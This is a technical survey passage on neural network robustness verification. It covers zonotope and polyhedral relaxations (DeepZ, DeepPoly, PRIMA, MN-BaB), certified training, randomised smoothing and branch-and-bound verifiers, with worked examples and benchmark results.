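Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, replaced the cutting and rejoining in 2018 with a rule made for ReLU. Their tool, DeepZ, encloses the graph of the function in a parallelogram with two vertical sides and two sides of slope λ. For an input a between l and u, with l < 0 < u, the area is (1 − λ)·u·(u − l) when λ is at most u/(u − l), and λ·(−l)·(u − l) when it is larger. The first expression falls as λ grows and the second rises, so the area is smallest at λ = u/(u − l). The rule is then

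ReLU(a) = λa + μ + μe, with μ = −ul/(2(u − l)),

where e is a new number between −1 and 1 that stands for the error.

In the example network y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), both a = x1 + x2 and b = x1 − x2 lie between −2 and 2, so λ and μ are both 0.5. Adding the two ReLUs gives

y = a/2 + b/2 + 1 + e1/2 + e2/2 = x1 + 1 + e1/2 + e2/2,

which lies between −1 and 3. The upper limit equals the one from the triangle relaxation. The lower limit is impossible for a sum of two ReLUs, but a parallelogram around the graph has to extend below zero.

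The rule treats each neuron separately, so DeepZ can process a whole layer in parallel. On a digit classifier with 88,500 neurons, it proved 97% of the test images robust to changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaging 133 seconds per image. The network had certified training, which makes robustness easier to prove. DeepZ also rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, so its proofs allow for floating-point error, which Reluplex's did not.

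### DeepPoly and back-substitution

DeepPoly drops the requirement that the two lines be parallel. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, give every neuron one upper line and one lower line, both written in terms of earlier neurons, and a numerical range. Their own illustration starts with the same two ReLUs as the example network, and the analysis runs as follows:

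1. The input ranges give −2 ≤ a ≤ 2 and −2 ≤ b ≤ 2.
2. The upper line for ReLU(a) is a/2 + 1, as in the triangle. The lower line is either 0 or a, whichever leaves the smaller area below the upper line. Here both areas are 4, and DeepPoly then takes 0. ReLU(b) gets the same lines.
3. Since y is the sum of the two ReLUs, 0 ≤ y ≤ a/2 + b/2 + 2.
4. Replacing a and b by their definitions in terms of the inputs turns the upper limit into x1 + 2.
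5. Since x1 is at most 1, y lies between 0 and 3.

Steps 3 to 5 are back-substitution. Without it, adding the numerical ranges of the two ReLUs would give a range from 0 to 4. If a neuron enters a sum with a negative weight, the upper limit of the sum uses that neuron's lower line. For ReLU(a) − ReLU(b), for example, the upper limit is a/2 + 1 − 0, which is at most 2.

Keeping both lower lines would be more precise, but the number of combinations would double with each neuron that had two lines. Most later tools kept DeepPoly's format. *CROWN*, a method developed separately in machine learning, computes equivalent bounds. DeepPoly fixes the slope of the lower line at 0 or 1, while current verifiers search for the best slope from 0 to 1, as *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes.

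Back-substitution also helps at the output. In the full illustration, which has another layer after these two ReLUs, one class scores between 1 and 5.5 and the other between 0 and 2. These ranges overlap, so they don't show which class wins. DeepPoly therefore adds a neuron for the difference between the scores and substitutes back from there. A term that both scores share cancels, which shows that the first score is always at least 1 higher than the second.

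In the image tests, DeepPoly's advantage over DeepZ depended on the type of network. On a fully connected digit classifier with 1,810 neurons and changes of up to 0.01 per pixel, DeepPoly proved robustness for 69% of the images, against 46% for DeepZ, and ran up to four times faster. On a convolutional network with 34,688 neurons and changes of up to 0.3, DeepPoly proved robustness for 43% of the images and took 88 seconds per image, while DeepZ proved it for 37% and took 17 seconds. DeepZ was faster there because each neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a few others, and its zonotope code exploits this better.

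Singh and colleagues also used DeepPoly to prove that a classifier with 610 neurons recognises a single image of the digit 3 after any rotation between −45 and 65 degrees, even if each pixel first changes by up to 0.001. One set of pixel ranges covering all these rotations was far too loose, so they divided the angles into 220 steps of half a degree, computed pixel ranges for each step from 300 smaller steps, and ran DeepPoly 220 times. The proof took about eight minutes.

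The SRI Lab, Vechev's group at ETH, gathered these analyses in a toolbox, the ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks (ERAN). Its code is now dated. ERAN could also search for exact answers on smaller networks. *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) had already combined the fast bounds with mixed-integer programming, so the group was using solvers alongside program analysis well before it built a branch-and-bound tool.

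### Relaxing several neurons together

The triangle relaxation allows y = 3 in the example because it treats the two ReLUs separately. In 2019 Singh and other members of the group addressed this with kPoly, which relaxes small groups of ReLUs jointly.

For the example, the joint analysis needs limits on a + b and a − b as well as on a and b. Since a + b = 2·x1 and a − b = 2·x2, both lie between −2 and 2. These limits confine the pair (a, b) to a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The diamond has four parts:

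| Part of the diamond | y | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0 | a + b | 2 |
| a ≥ 0, b ≤ 0 | a | 2 |
| a ≤ 0, b ≥ 0 | b | 2 |
| a ≤ 0, b ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four parts satisfy ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) ≤ 2, and so does every average of points from different parts. The smallest convex shape around the four parts therefore satisfies it too. The verifier can add this inequality to its linear program and obtain the exact maximum without splitting the whole query into cases. This requires the limits on a + b and a − b. If the analysis used only the fact that a and b each lie between −2 and 2, the joint shape would be no tighter than the two triangles and the bound would stay at 3.

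The small shapes take a long time to compute. A group of k ReLUs has k inputs and k outputs, so kPoly had to find a convex hull, the smallest convex shape around a set, in 2k dimensions. The standard algorithm takes several minutes for each group of four ReLUs. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) cut this to under 50 milliseconds. For two ReLUs, it splits the diamond into four parts, in each of which both functions are linear. It then adds one output variable at a time and joins neighbouring parts after each addition, so much of the work happens in fewer dimensions. The joining algorithm is approximate, but its errors can only enlarge the shape, and the loss of precision was marginal for groups of three. The speed let PRIMA process up to a hundred times as many groups. Müller and colleagues found that many groups of three worked better than fewer large ones.

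One of their comparisons used a normally trained digit classifier with 510 neurons and changes of up to 0.026 per pixel. Of 1,000 images, PRIMA proved robustness for 510, taking 159 seconds per image, and kPoly for 441, taking 307 seconds. DeepPoly proved it for about 160. Any verifier could have proved at most 842, so PRIMA left 332 images undecided even on a network this small.

PRIMA also handles activation functions other than ReLU. Its evaluation included a steering network with 107,000 neurons that takes camera images. When each pixel could change by up to 2/255, PRIMA confined the predicted steering angle to a range 16.5 degrees wide on average. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2021) presents GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors that gives the same bounds. In the same test, GPUPoly's range was 19.6 degrees wide on average. With changes of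 up to 1/255, GPUPoly needed 1.6 seconds per image and PRIMA needed 130.

### Why the group added branch-and-bound

PRIMA analyses a network in a single pass, so if its relaxation is too loose for a query, it returns "unknown", and extra time doesn't help. Branch-and-bound tools from other groups could keep splitting a query into cases, and they bounded each case quickly on graphics processors. In *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022) argue that such tools do well on small networks, where few ReLUs are undecided and each split simplifies the problem a lot. They argue that on larger networks, or networks trained with less regard for verification, each split changes little and the number of cases becomes unmanageable. Their tool, MN-BaB, uses PRIMA's joint constraints to tighten the bound in each case, so it needs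 fewer cases.

PRIMA gave its constraints to a linear programming solver, which ran on ordinary processors and was too slow to call for thousands of cases. MN-BaB instead adds each constraint to the quantity it is bounding, multiplied by a weight γ ≥ 0. In the example, the joint constraint says that 2 − y is never negative, so

y ≤ y + γ(2 − y) = (1 − γ)y + 2γ.

Back-substitution alone gives y ≤ 3. With γ = 0.5, the right-hand side is at most 1.5 + 1 = 2.5, which proves the property. With γ = 1, it is exactly 2. Any non-negative γ gives a valid bound, so MN-BaB can improve the weights by gradient steps on a graphics processor and stop at any time.

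MN-BaB also uses the weights to choose which ReLU to split next. A large γ means that the bound depends heavily on that constraint, so the tool gives higher scores to ReLUs whose constraints matter more. It divides each score by the estimated amount of computation needed to update the bounds, because splitting a ReLU in an early layer forces the tool to update more of the network.

Ferrari and colleagues tested each ingredient on ResNet6-A, an image classifier with residual connections, which let a layer's input skip past it. They used 100 images and allowed each pixel to change by up to 1/255. The network classified 84 of the images correctly, and at most 75 could be robust to these changes.

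| Version of MN-BaB | Images verified | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, neurons relaxed separately | 30 | 0.4 s |
| One pass, joint constraints | 39 | 13 s |
| Branching, neurons relaxed separately | 46 | 219 s |
| Branching, joint constraints, new choice of splits | 55 | 171 s |

Branching therefore helped more than joint constraints did, and the two worked best together. *beta-CROWN*, the leading branch-and-bound tool at the time, verified 52 images out of 100 in 263 seconds each, only three fewer than MN-BaB. The "up to 28%" improvement in the paper's abstract matches a result on a deeper network, where MN-BaB verified 23 images and *beta-CROWN* 18. On these residual networks, MN-BaB's reduction in time was more consistent than its gain in images verified.

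The older approach also did better than expected. On a digit classifier with 3,604 neurons, ERAN verified 73.2% of the images, which was every image that could be robust, while MN-BaB verified 71.0%. Ferrari and colleagues concluded that the field had been competing on networks that were too easy.

### What convex analyses cannot prove

The group also studied what such analyses could achieve with the best possible network. Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2020 that for any continuous function there is a ReLU network that approximates it as closely as one likes and on which plain interval bounds are nearly exact. A year later Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved that, for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true property about those points that interval analysis cannot prove. The theorems are compatible because the first lets the designer build a network for a known function,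 accepting a small error, while the second chooses the property after the network is fixed.

The triangle relaxation can also give loose bounds. For example, a network can compute the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1 as x1 + ReLU(x2 − x1). The triangle bounds the ReLU above by (x2 − x1)/2 + 1/2, so the output is at most (x1 + x2 + 1)/2. At x1 = x2 = 1 this gives 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. Rewriting the network might make this bound exact, but Baader, Müller, Mao and Vechev proved that no ReLU network for this function gives exact bounds on every input box when the analysis relaxes each neuron separately.

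Joint relaxations don't remove the barrier either. Suppose one layer outputs x and |x|, with x between −1 and 1, and the next layer recomputes |x| from the first output and subtracts it from the second. The result is always 0. But a convex shape that contains both (−1, 1) and (1, 1) also contains their midpoint, (0, 1), where the result is 1. An analysis that encloses the first layer's outputs in a convex shape therefore cannot prove that the result is 0, however well it handles the next layer. Mao, Zhang and Vechev proved a general version that holds even if the analysis treats any fixed number of layers together. They also showed that splitting the input region into suitable convex pieces restores completeness, a theoretical reason for the group's move to branch-and-bound.

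### Training with small boxes

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. In *Safe and Robust Deep Learning*, Singh lists two systems from the group's early years, ERAN for verification and DiffAI for training. DiffAI runs the analysis on each training example and adjusts the weights to improve the resulting bounds. Training with interval bounds narrows the intervals, which often makes the network less accurate on ordinary images.

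SABR, which Müller, Eckert, Fischer and Vechev published in 2022, uses intervals on only a small part of the input region. It runs an attack to find a bad input, then propagates a small box around it. In the example network, the intervals for the whole region give y ≤ 4. A box of half-width 0.1 around (0.9, 0) gives a ≤ 1.1 and b ≤ 1.1, so y ≤ 2.2, much closer to the true maximum of 2. The small box does not give a sound bound for the whole region, but this is acceptable in training because a complete verifier, MN-BaB in SABR's case, provides the proof afterwards. SABR improved both ordinary and certified accuracy over earlier methods. Mao, Balauca and Vechev later retrained the competing methods under equal conditions for the CTBench benchmark and found that the advantages claimed for recent methods shrank considerably.

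### Illinois, and Zurich after MN-BaB

Singh moved to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, where his group works on reducing the computation needed for repeated verification and on the correctness of the analyses. With Shubham Ugare and others, he built IVAN (2023), which re-verifies a network after its developers change it, for example by rounding its weights to save memory. IVAN takes the tree of case splits from the original proof, drops the splits that achieved little, and starts the new proof from the rest. In the example network, all three leaves of the tree had a bound of 2 against a threshold of 2.5, so every leaf would still be proved after a small change to the weights. IVAN was on average 2.4 times faster than starting afresh on image classifiers and 3.8 times faster on ACAS Xu. Marabou's learned conflicts, by contrast, carry over between queries about a single network.

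ProveSound (2025), by Avaljot Singh, Gagandeep Singh and colleagues, checks whether the rules used in an analysis are sound. Researchers normally prove this by hand. For DeepPoly's upper line, they must show that a ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l) whenever 0 ≤ a ≤ u, and multiplying out reduces this to a ≤ u. Rules for other layers are much longer, and a mistake in one could invalidate every proof that relies on it. To use ProveSound, a developer writes the rules in a small language called ConstraintFlow. The tool builds a symbolic piece of network that stands for any real one, and uses an SMT solver to look for values that obey the limits before a step and break them after it. If none exist, the rule is sound for networks of every size. The check covers only the mathematics of the rule, so a programming error in the verifier could still produce a wrong answer.

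The development of verifiers slowed in Zurich. MN-BaB finished second in the 2022 competition, but Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, list no ETH tool among that year's eight entrants. Two of the listed tools, Marabou and Stony Brook's nnenum, used DeepPoly-style bounds, which nnenum had added only that year. Work on joint relaxations also continues, for example in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026). By 2025 much of the SRI Lab's research was on large language models, including MathArena, which tests them on newly published mathematics competition problems. Mao and Vechev continued to work on certified training and the theory of relaxations.

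## CMU, Stanford and DeepMind: robustness certificates from machine learning

Machine-learning researchers took up verification because defences against adversarial attacks kept failing. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (2017), Eric Wong and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) complain that, before the reviews for one leading conference were finished, attackers had broken many of the defences submitted to it. They wanted a certificate, meaning a computed limit on the harm that any attack of a stated size can do. Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang, who were not part of the Marabou team, had the same aim at Stanford. A group at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, began similar work in 2018.

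Most verifier builders took the network as given, but these researchers were mostly free to change it, so they needed different things from a bound. The bound must be fast, because training computes it for every image at every step, and differentiable, so that gradient steps can improve it. It can be loose on ordinary networks, because training can adjust the weights to make it tight.

The usual defence, adversarial training, runs an attack on each image and trains on the result. The attack may miss the worst input, so the program minimises a loss that is lower than the worst-case loss, and the gap is largest where the attack works badly. Training can instead minimise an upper bound on the worst-case loss. It then tends to avoid weights for which the bound is loose, because the bound overestimates the loss there.

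### A linear program solved by one backward pass

Wong and Kolter started from the triangle relaxation, which turns the search for the worst input into a linear program. Solving one for every image and every wrong class would take far too long during training. Every linear program, however, has a dual, a second problem in which any admissible solution gives a valid limit on the first. For this program, a good dual solution comes from a single backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network. For the example network, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), the pass runs as follows:

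1. The output gets weight 1, and so each ReLU also gets weight 1.
2. Both ReLUs are undecided, with inputs from l = −2 to u = 2. The pass multiplies their weights by u/(u − l), which leaves 0.5 each.
3. Going back through the first layer gives x1 the weight 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and x2 the weight 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.
4. Each input contributes the size of its weight times its allowed change, here 1 and 0. Each undecided ReLU contributes its weight times −l, here 1.

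The total is 3, the same as with the triangle. The pass needs the bounds l and u for every neuron. The method computes them in the same way, layer by layer, and this takes most of the time. Training a small digit classifier took about five hours on one graphics processor and used between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training.

The program then trains on the worst scores that the bound permits. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the results were:

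| Training | Ordinary error | Error under attack | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| On the dual bound | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |

Certified error counts every test image that the network misclassifies or that the bound fails to certify, so no attack within the limit can cause a higher error rate. Ordinary error rose only slightly on digits, but on pictures of clothing it rose from 9.36% to 21.73%.

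The input term in step 4 penalises the sizes of the weights, so training made the filters very sparse, and some were entirely zero. The other term counts only undecided ReLUs, so training left few of them. In the third layer, about 90% of the neurons were inactive for every allowed input. This made the bound tighter and quicker to compute, but too many inactive neurons can make the network's output constant. If training subtracted 2 from the input of each ReLU in the example, both would always be inactive and the bound would be exact, but y would be 0 whatever the input.

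### The semidefinite certificate

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, instead bounded the slope of a network with one hidden layer. The output cannot rise by more than the allowed input change times the steepest slope in the region. In the example, s1 and s2 are each 1 if the corresponding ReLU is active and 0 if it is inactive. The slope of y is s1 + s2 in the x1 direction and s1 − s2 in the x2 direction. Since y is 0 at the centre and each input can move by 1, y is at most the largest value of |s1 + s2| + |s1 − s2|, which is 2.

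With hundreds of ReLUs this maximum is hard to find. The problem resembles MAXCUT, the NP-hard task of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. MAXCUT has a well-known approximation, a semidefinite relaxation, and the Stanford researchers adapted it. They rewrite the expression as a sum of products of variables between −1 and 1, which for the example gives

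t1 + σ1(t1 + t2)/2 + σ2(t1 − t2)/2,

where t1 and t2 stand for the signs of the two slopes and σ = 2s − 1. The relaxation replaces each variable by a vector of length at most 1, and each product by a dot product. Vectors have more freedom than numbers: t1 and t2 can now be at right angles, so that t1 + t2 and t1 − t2 both have length √2. The maximum rises from 2 to 1 + √2, about 2.41. This is enough to prove y ≤ 2.5 without splitting into cases.

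The expression depends only on the weights, so one solution per pair of classes covers every image. Solving for all 45 pairs of digits still took around eight hours. For training, Raghunathan and colleagues therefore used the dual again, which reduces the work to finding the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. Their network had 500 hidden neurons and an ordinary error of 4.2%, and they certified that no attack of size 0.1 could push the error above 35%. Wong and Kolter's 5.82% came from a deeper, convolutional network, which the Stanford method couldn't handle. On networks of the same small design, the two approaches compared like this:

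| Bound used in training | Error under attack | Semidefinite certified error | Linear certified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Linear | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Each certificate gave almost no useful guarantees on the network trained for the other, although attacks suggested that both networks were fairly robust. A mismatch between the bound and the training can therefore produce a poor certified error even if the network is fairly robust. The Stanford group's next relaxation, in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), applied to any ReLU network and gave useful guarantees on three networks trained without it.

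### DeepMind's Lagrangian dual

Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, did want to verify networks as they found them, and left training to future work. They also wanted to cover smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, which most solvers couldn't handle. Their method adds the equations linking the layers to the quantity being maximised, each multiplied by a weight, as MN-BaB later did with joint constraints. With the same weight μ for both equations, the example becomes

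ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) + μ(x1 + x2 − a) + μ(x1 − x2 − b),

where a and b may now take any values from −2 to 2, whatever x1 and x2 are. For anything the real network can do, both brackets are 0. The maximum is therefore a valid upper bound for any μ. It is also easy to compute, because the expression splits into separate parts for a, b and the inputs. With μ = 0 the bound is 4, as with plain intervals. With μ = 0.25 it is 3.5, and with μ = 0.5 it is 3. The full method gives each equation its own weight and, like MN-BaB, improves the weights by gradient steps.

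Dvijotham and colleagues proved that for ReLU networks the best weights give exactly the linear programming bound, so 3 is also the limit here. They tested mainly on sigmoid and similar networks, with 300 seconds per query, and got nearly exact results for changes of up to two brightness levels. They also bounded a less usual property, which was how often an attacker who altered the inputs by up to 3% could flip a network's daily prediction of whether a GitHub project would reach 40 commits within 250 days. DeepMind later collected its bounding methods in an open library, jax_verify. Researchers at Oxford used related duals inside branch-and-bound.

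### The convex relaxation barrier

No method that replaces each activation function separately with a convex shape can do better than three on the example. This family includes the CMU dual, DeepZ, DeepPoly and CROWN. For ReLU, the tightest such shape is the triangle. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues proved that the triangle's linear program, the dual of that program and DeepMind's Lagrangian dual all have the same optimum. A better algorithm in this family may reach that optimum faster, but it can't give a tighter bound.

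Salman and colleagues then measured how much the fast methods lose by stopping short of the optimum. They solved the linear programs exactly for networks trained on digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, which took more than 22 years of processor time. The exact optimum certified only slightly larger changes than Wong and Kolter's quick bound. The smallest changes that attacks needed were 1.5 to 5 times larger than the certified ones. Weak attacks could explain part of that gap, but where they had exact answers from a MILP solver, these suggested that the bounds were loose as well.

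The barrier applies only if each activation function is relaxed separately, as a function of its single input. It does not apply to the semidefinite relaxation, as the bound of 2.41 shows, or to ETH Zurich's joint constraints. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past it while still handling one neuron at a time, by relaxing the ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it. In the example, ReLU(x1 + x2) is never more than 1 + x2, because x1 is at most 1 and x2 is at least −1. Likewise, ReLU(x1 − x2) is never more than 1 − x2. Adding the two gives y ≤ 2, the exact maximum.

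### Why the loosest bound trained the best networks

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that tight bounds matter less in training than researchers had assumed. They trained on plain interval bounds and beat the more precise methods. Wong and Kolter had dismissed intervals with good reason, since they can be very loose. On one small random network, an output that actually stayed between 1.81 and 1.85 got an interval from −11.68 to 13.47.

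Interval bound propagation stores a midpoint and a radius for each neuron. A linear layer multiplies the midpoints by the weights and the radii by the absolute values of the weights, so the calculation takes about as long as running the network twice. On the example it gives 4. Training directly on this bound is unstable, so the DeepMind researchers made several changes. Their loss combines the ordinary loss with the loss on the worst scores that the intervals permit. It starts as the ordinary loss alone and ends with equal weight on both. The size of the allowed input change starts at 0 and grows slowly, sometimes beyond the size used in testing. They also merged the last layer with the comparison between classes, which makes the bound somewhat tighter.

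| Images | Change per pixel | Best earlier certified error | Interval training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 3.67% | 2.23% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 19.32% | 8.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 78.22% | 67.96% |

Gowal and colleagues calculated their certified errors with a MILP solver, at ten minutes per image, so that the result would not depend on the bound used in training. They counted an image as an error if the solver and a fallback both failed, so the true errors may be slightly lower. They also trained a classifier on shrunken photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Its certified error was 93.87%, compared with 99.9% for guessing.

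They had two explanations for the success. The first is that intervals need much less computation, which left time for larger networks and a longer search for good settings. Training on linear relaxations can take hundreds of times longer than ordinary training, as *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) reports. The largest network in the main comparison had 230,000 hidden neurons, while the largest design taken from Wong and Kolter had 47,000. The second explanation is that, with the right loss and schedule, training finds weights for which even intervals are tight. The low errors certified by an exact solver fit both explanations. Because the bound, the network size and the amount of tuning all changed together, these experiments don't show how much each contributed.

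Nikola Jovanović and colleagues at ETH Zurich later argued that computation is only part of the problem, because some tighter bounds are also harder to optimise. DeepPoly, for example, chooses between two lower lines for each ReLU. For inputs from −2 to u, the choice switches as soon as u passes 2, and the lower limit drops from 0 to −2. A tiny change in the weights can therefore make the bound jump, whereas interval bounds change gradually. The same rule can make a supposedly tighter method looser than interval bounds. Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, observed that CROWN often gives very loose bounds on interval-trained networks, and proved that it is always tighter than intervals if it chooses its lines suitably. They also saw most neurons die during interval training, which could limit what the network can learn.

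ETH Zurich's SABR was one of several later attempts to keep the speed of intervals without forcing the network to become so simple.

### Randomised smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), from Kolter's group, presents a certificate that can be computed without examining the network's internals. The method turns any classifier into a new one that adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the class the original picks most often.

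Suppose the original classifier picks class A for a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half. An attacker who moves the input by a distance d shifts all the noisy copies by the same distance. The share of A falls most when the boundary between classes is flat and at right angles to the move. It then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, no move shorter than 0.64 can change the answer.

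The method works on networks of any size because it only has to run them. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of full-size ImageNet images against changes of up to 0.5, while interval training had certified about 6% of shrunken ones. These figures aren't directly comparable because they allow different changes. The 0.5 is a straight-line distance over all 150,528 pixel values, so an attacker who spreads it evenly can change each value by only a third of a brightness level. The interval figure allowed every value to change by a full level.

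The guarantee is also probabilistic. Nobody can compute p exactly, so the program estimates it from samples, and each certificate has a small chance of being wrong (0.1% in the CMU tests). The certificate covers the smoothed classifier, not the original network. Every prediction needs many runs of the network, which a collision-avoidance system may not have time for. The theorem concerns distance from one input, so it doesn't cover rules such as "clear of conflict whenever the other aircraft is far away".

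For image classifiers, many researchers accepted those terms. Hadi Salman, first author of the barrier paper, published on smoothing himself that year. Researchers also applied smoothing to problems that verifiers don't address. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) generalises the guarantee to other kinds of noise and to randomising things other than the classifier's input. Adding noise to the training labels, for example, gives a certificate that limits what an attacker can achieve by falsifying some of them.

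### Certified training in 2026

Deterministic certificates have improved slowly since then. The 2026 competition included a benchmark called Challenging Certified Training, for which Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six convolutional networks with a recent method, MTL-IBP. It mixes the loss under attack with the interval loss. Ladner and colleagues report how the networks did when alpha-beta-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network:

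| Images and change per pixel | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

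DeepMind's interval training had already reached about 32% certified accuracy at 8/255 in 2018, so the gain over nearly eight years is three to four percentage points.

In all, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries timed out. Run one after another, those 2,994 would take about 35 days. Certified accuracy counts a timeout as a failure, so at 2/255 the standard network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 66.0% to 72.6%, and the wide network's anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%. These ranges overlap, so the results don't show which network is more robust. Kaulen chose the benchmark's 60 queries to cover the whole range of difficulty, including 18 on which alpha-beta-CROWN had timed out.

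None of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition came from CMU, Stanford or DeepMind, but CMU researchers helped propose two of the benchmarks, one on camera movement in indoor robots and one on safety certificates for controllers. DeepMind's line of work continued more through people than through a tool. Rudy Bunel, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and Robert Stanforth, who worked on the 2018 interval paper, later developed MTL-IBP with Alessandro De Palma, Pawan Kumar and Alessio Lomuscio. It was published in 2024.

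## Oxford and Liverpool: branch-and-bound and probabilistic model checking

Two groups at Oxford took up neural network verification at about the same time. In the engineering department, Rudy Bunel worked with Philip Torr and M. Pawan Kumar of the OVAL group (Optimisation for Vision and Learning). Torr and Kumar had studied convex relaxations for computer vision tasks such as labelling every pixel of an image. In the computer science department, Marta Kwiatkowska led the development of PRISM, a model checker for systems that behave partly at random. Xiaowei Huang worked with her before moving to Liverpool.

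### One scheme for the complete verifiers

By 2017 the complete verifiers included Reluplex, several MILP encodings, and Planet, an SMT-based tool by Rüdiger Ehlers. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) showed that all of them are forms of branch-and-bound.

They first add layers to the network so that the property holds exactly when a single output stays positive. For y ≤ 2.5 on the example network, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), that output is 2.5 − y. Units that take a maximum can express "or" and "and", so one query can cover a property that Katz and colleagues had to divide into several. Verification then means finding the sign of the output's minimum. The program keeps a list of cases and repeats these steps:

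1. Take a case from the list.
2. Split it into smaller cases.
3. Compute two limits on the minimum in each new case. Any run of the network gives an upper limit, and a relaxation gives a lower one.
4. Stop with a violation if an upper limit is below 0. Discard every case whose lower limit is above 0, and put the others on the list.

On the example, running the network at (1, 0) gives an upper limit of 0.5 and the triangle relaxation gives a lower limit of −0.5, so the program has to split. The tools differ in how they pick a case, how they split it, and how they bound it:

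| Tool | Next case | Split | First upper bound on y in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | left to the SMT engine | a ReLU that needed too many repairs | 4 |
| Planet | no ranking | a ReLU, no ranking | 3 |
| MILP solver | the solver's own rules | a 0-or-1 variable standing for a ReLU's state | 3 |
| BaBSB (Oxford) | the case with the worst bound | the range of one input | 3 |

Reluplex starts at 4 because its relaxation only requires a ReLU's output to be at least 0, at least its input, and at most u. Planet introduced the triangle's upper line to verification. A MILP solver gets the same triangle when it temporarily lets its 0-or-1 variables take fractional values.

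### The 2017 comparison

Bunel and colleagues ran all the tools on one processor core with a two-hour limit per query. Of 188 ACAS Xu queries, Reluplex solved 149. BaBSB, the best of the new methods, solved 185 within one hour and reached Reluplex's total about a hundred times faster. Some of that gap may come from the linear programming software, because Reluplex and Planet used the free library GLPK and the Oxford methods used Gurobi.

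To find out what produced the gain, the group built variants of its method and measured the time per case on 20 of the queries:

| Method | Split | Relaxation | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSB | input chosen by a quick estimate | rebuilt for each case | 1.81 s |
| BaB | input with the widest range | rebuilt for each case | 2.11 s |
| reluBaB | first undecided ReLU | rebuilt for each case | 1.69 s |
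| Reluplex | ReLU repaired too often | looser than the triangle | 0.30 s |
| MILP solver | solver's choice | solver's choice | 0.017 s |
| Planet | ReLU, no ranking | built once | 0.0015 s |

Planet handled a case about a thousand times faster than reluBaB, though reluBaB solved many more queries. Both split on ReLUs and use the triangle relaxation, but only reluBaB recalculates the range of every neuron after each split.

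If the verifier cuts the example network's input region at x1 = 0, both a = x1 + x2 and b = x1 − x2 lie between −1 and 2 in the half with x1 ≥ 0. The old triangles, built for −2 to 2, still give y ≤ 3 there. The new upper lines are 2(a + 1)/3 and 2(b + 1)/3, which add up to (4·x1 + 4)/3, so y is at most 2.67. Cutting this half again at x2 = 0 lowers the bound to 2.5 in both quarters, which is just enough. In the half with x1 ≤ 0, y is at most 1.33, so that half needs no further cut.

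BaBSB uses Wong and Kolter's one-pass bound to choose which input to cut. For each input it estimates the bounds of both halves, then picks the cut whose worse half has the best bound. In the ACAS Xu tests this produced about a tenth as many cases as cutting the widest range. Because the rule compares only the worse halves, it can miss a better cut. In the example, cutting at x2 = 0 gives bounds of 2.67 in both halves, and cutting at x1 = 0 gives 2.67 and 1.33. The rule rates these cuts equally, although the cut at x1 = 0 finishes one half at once.

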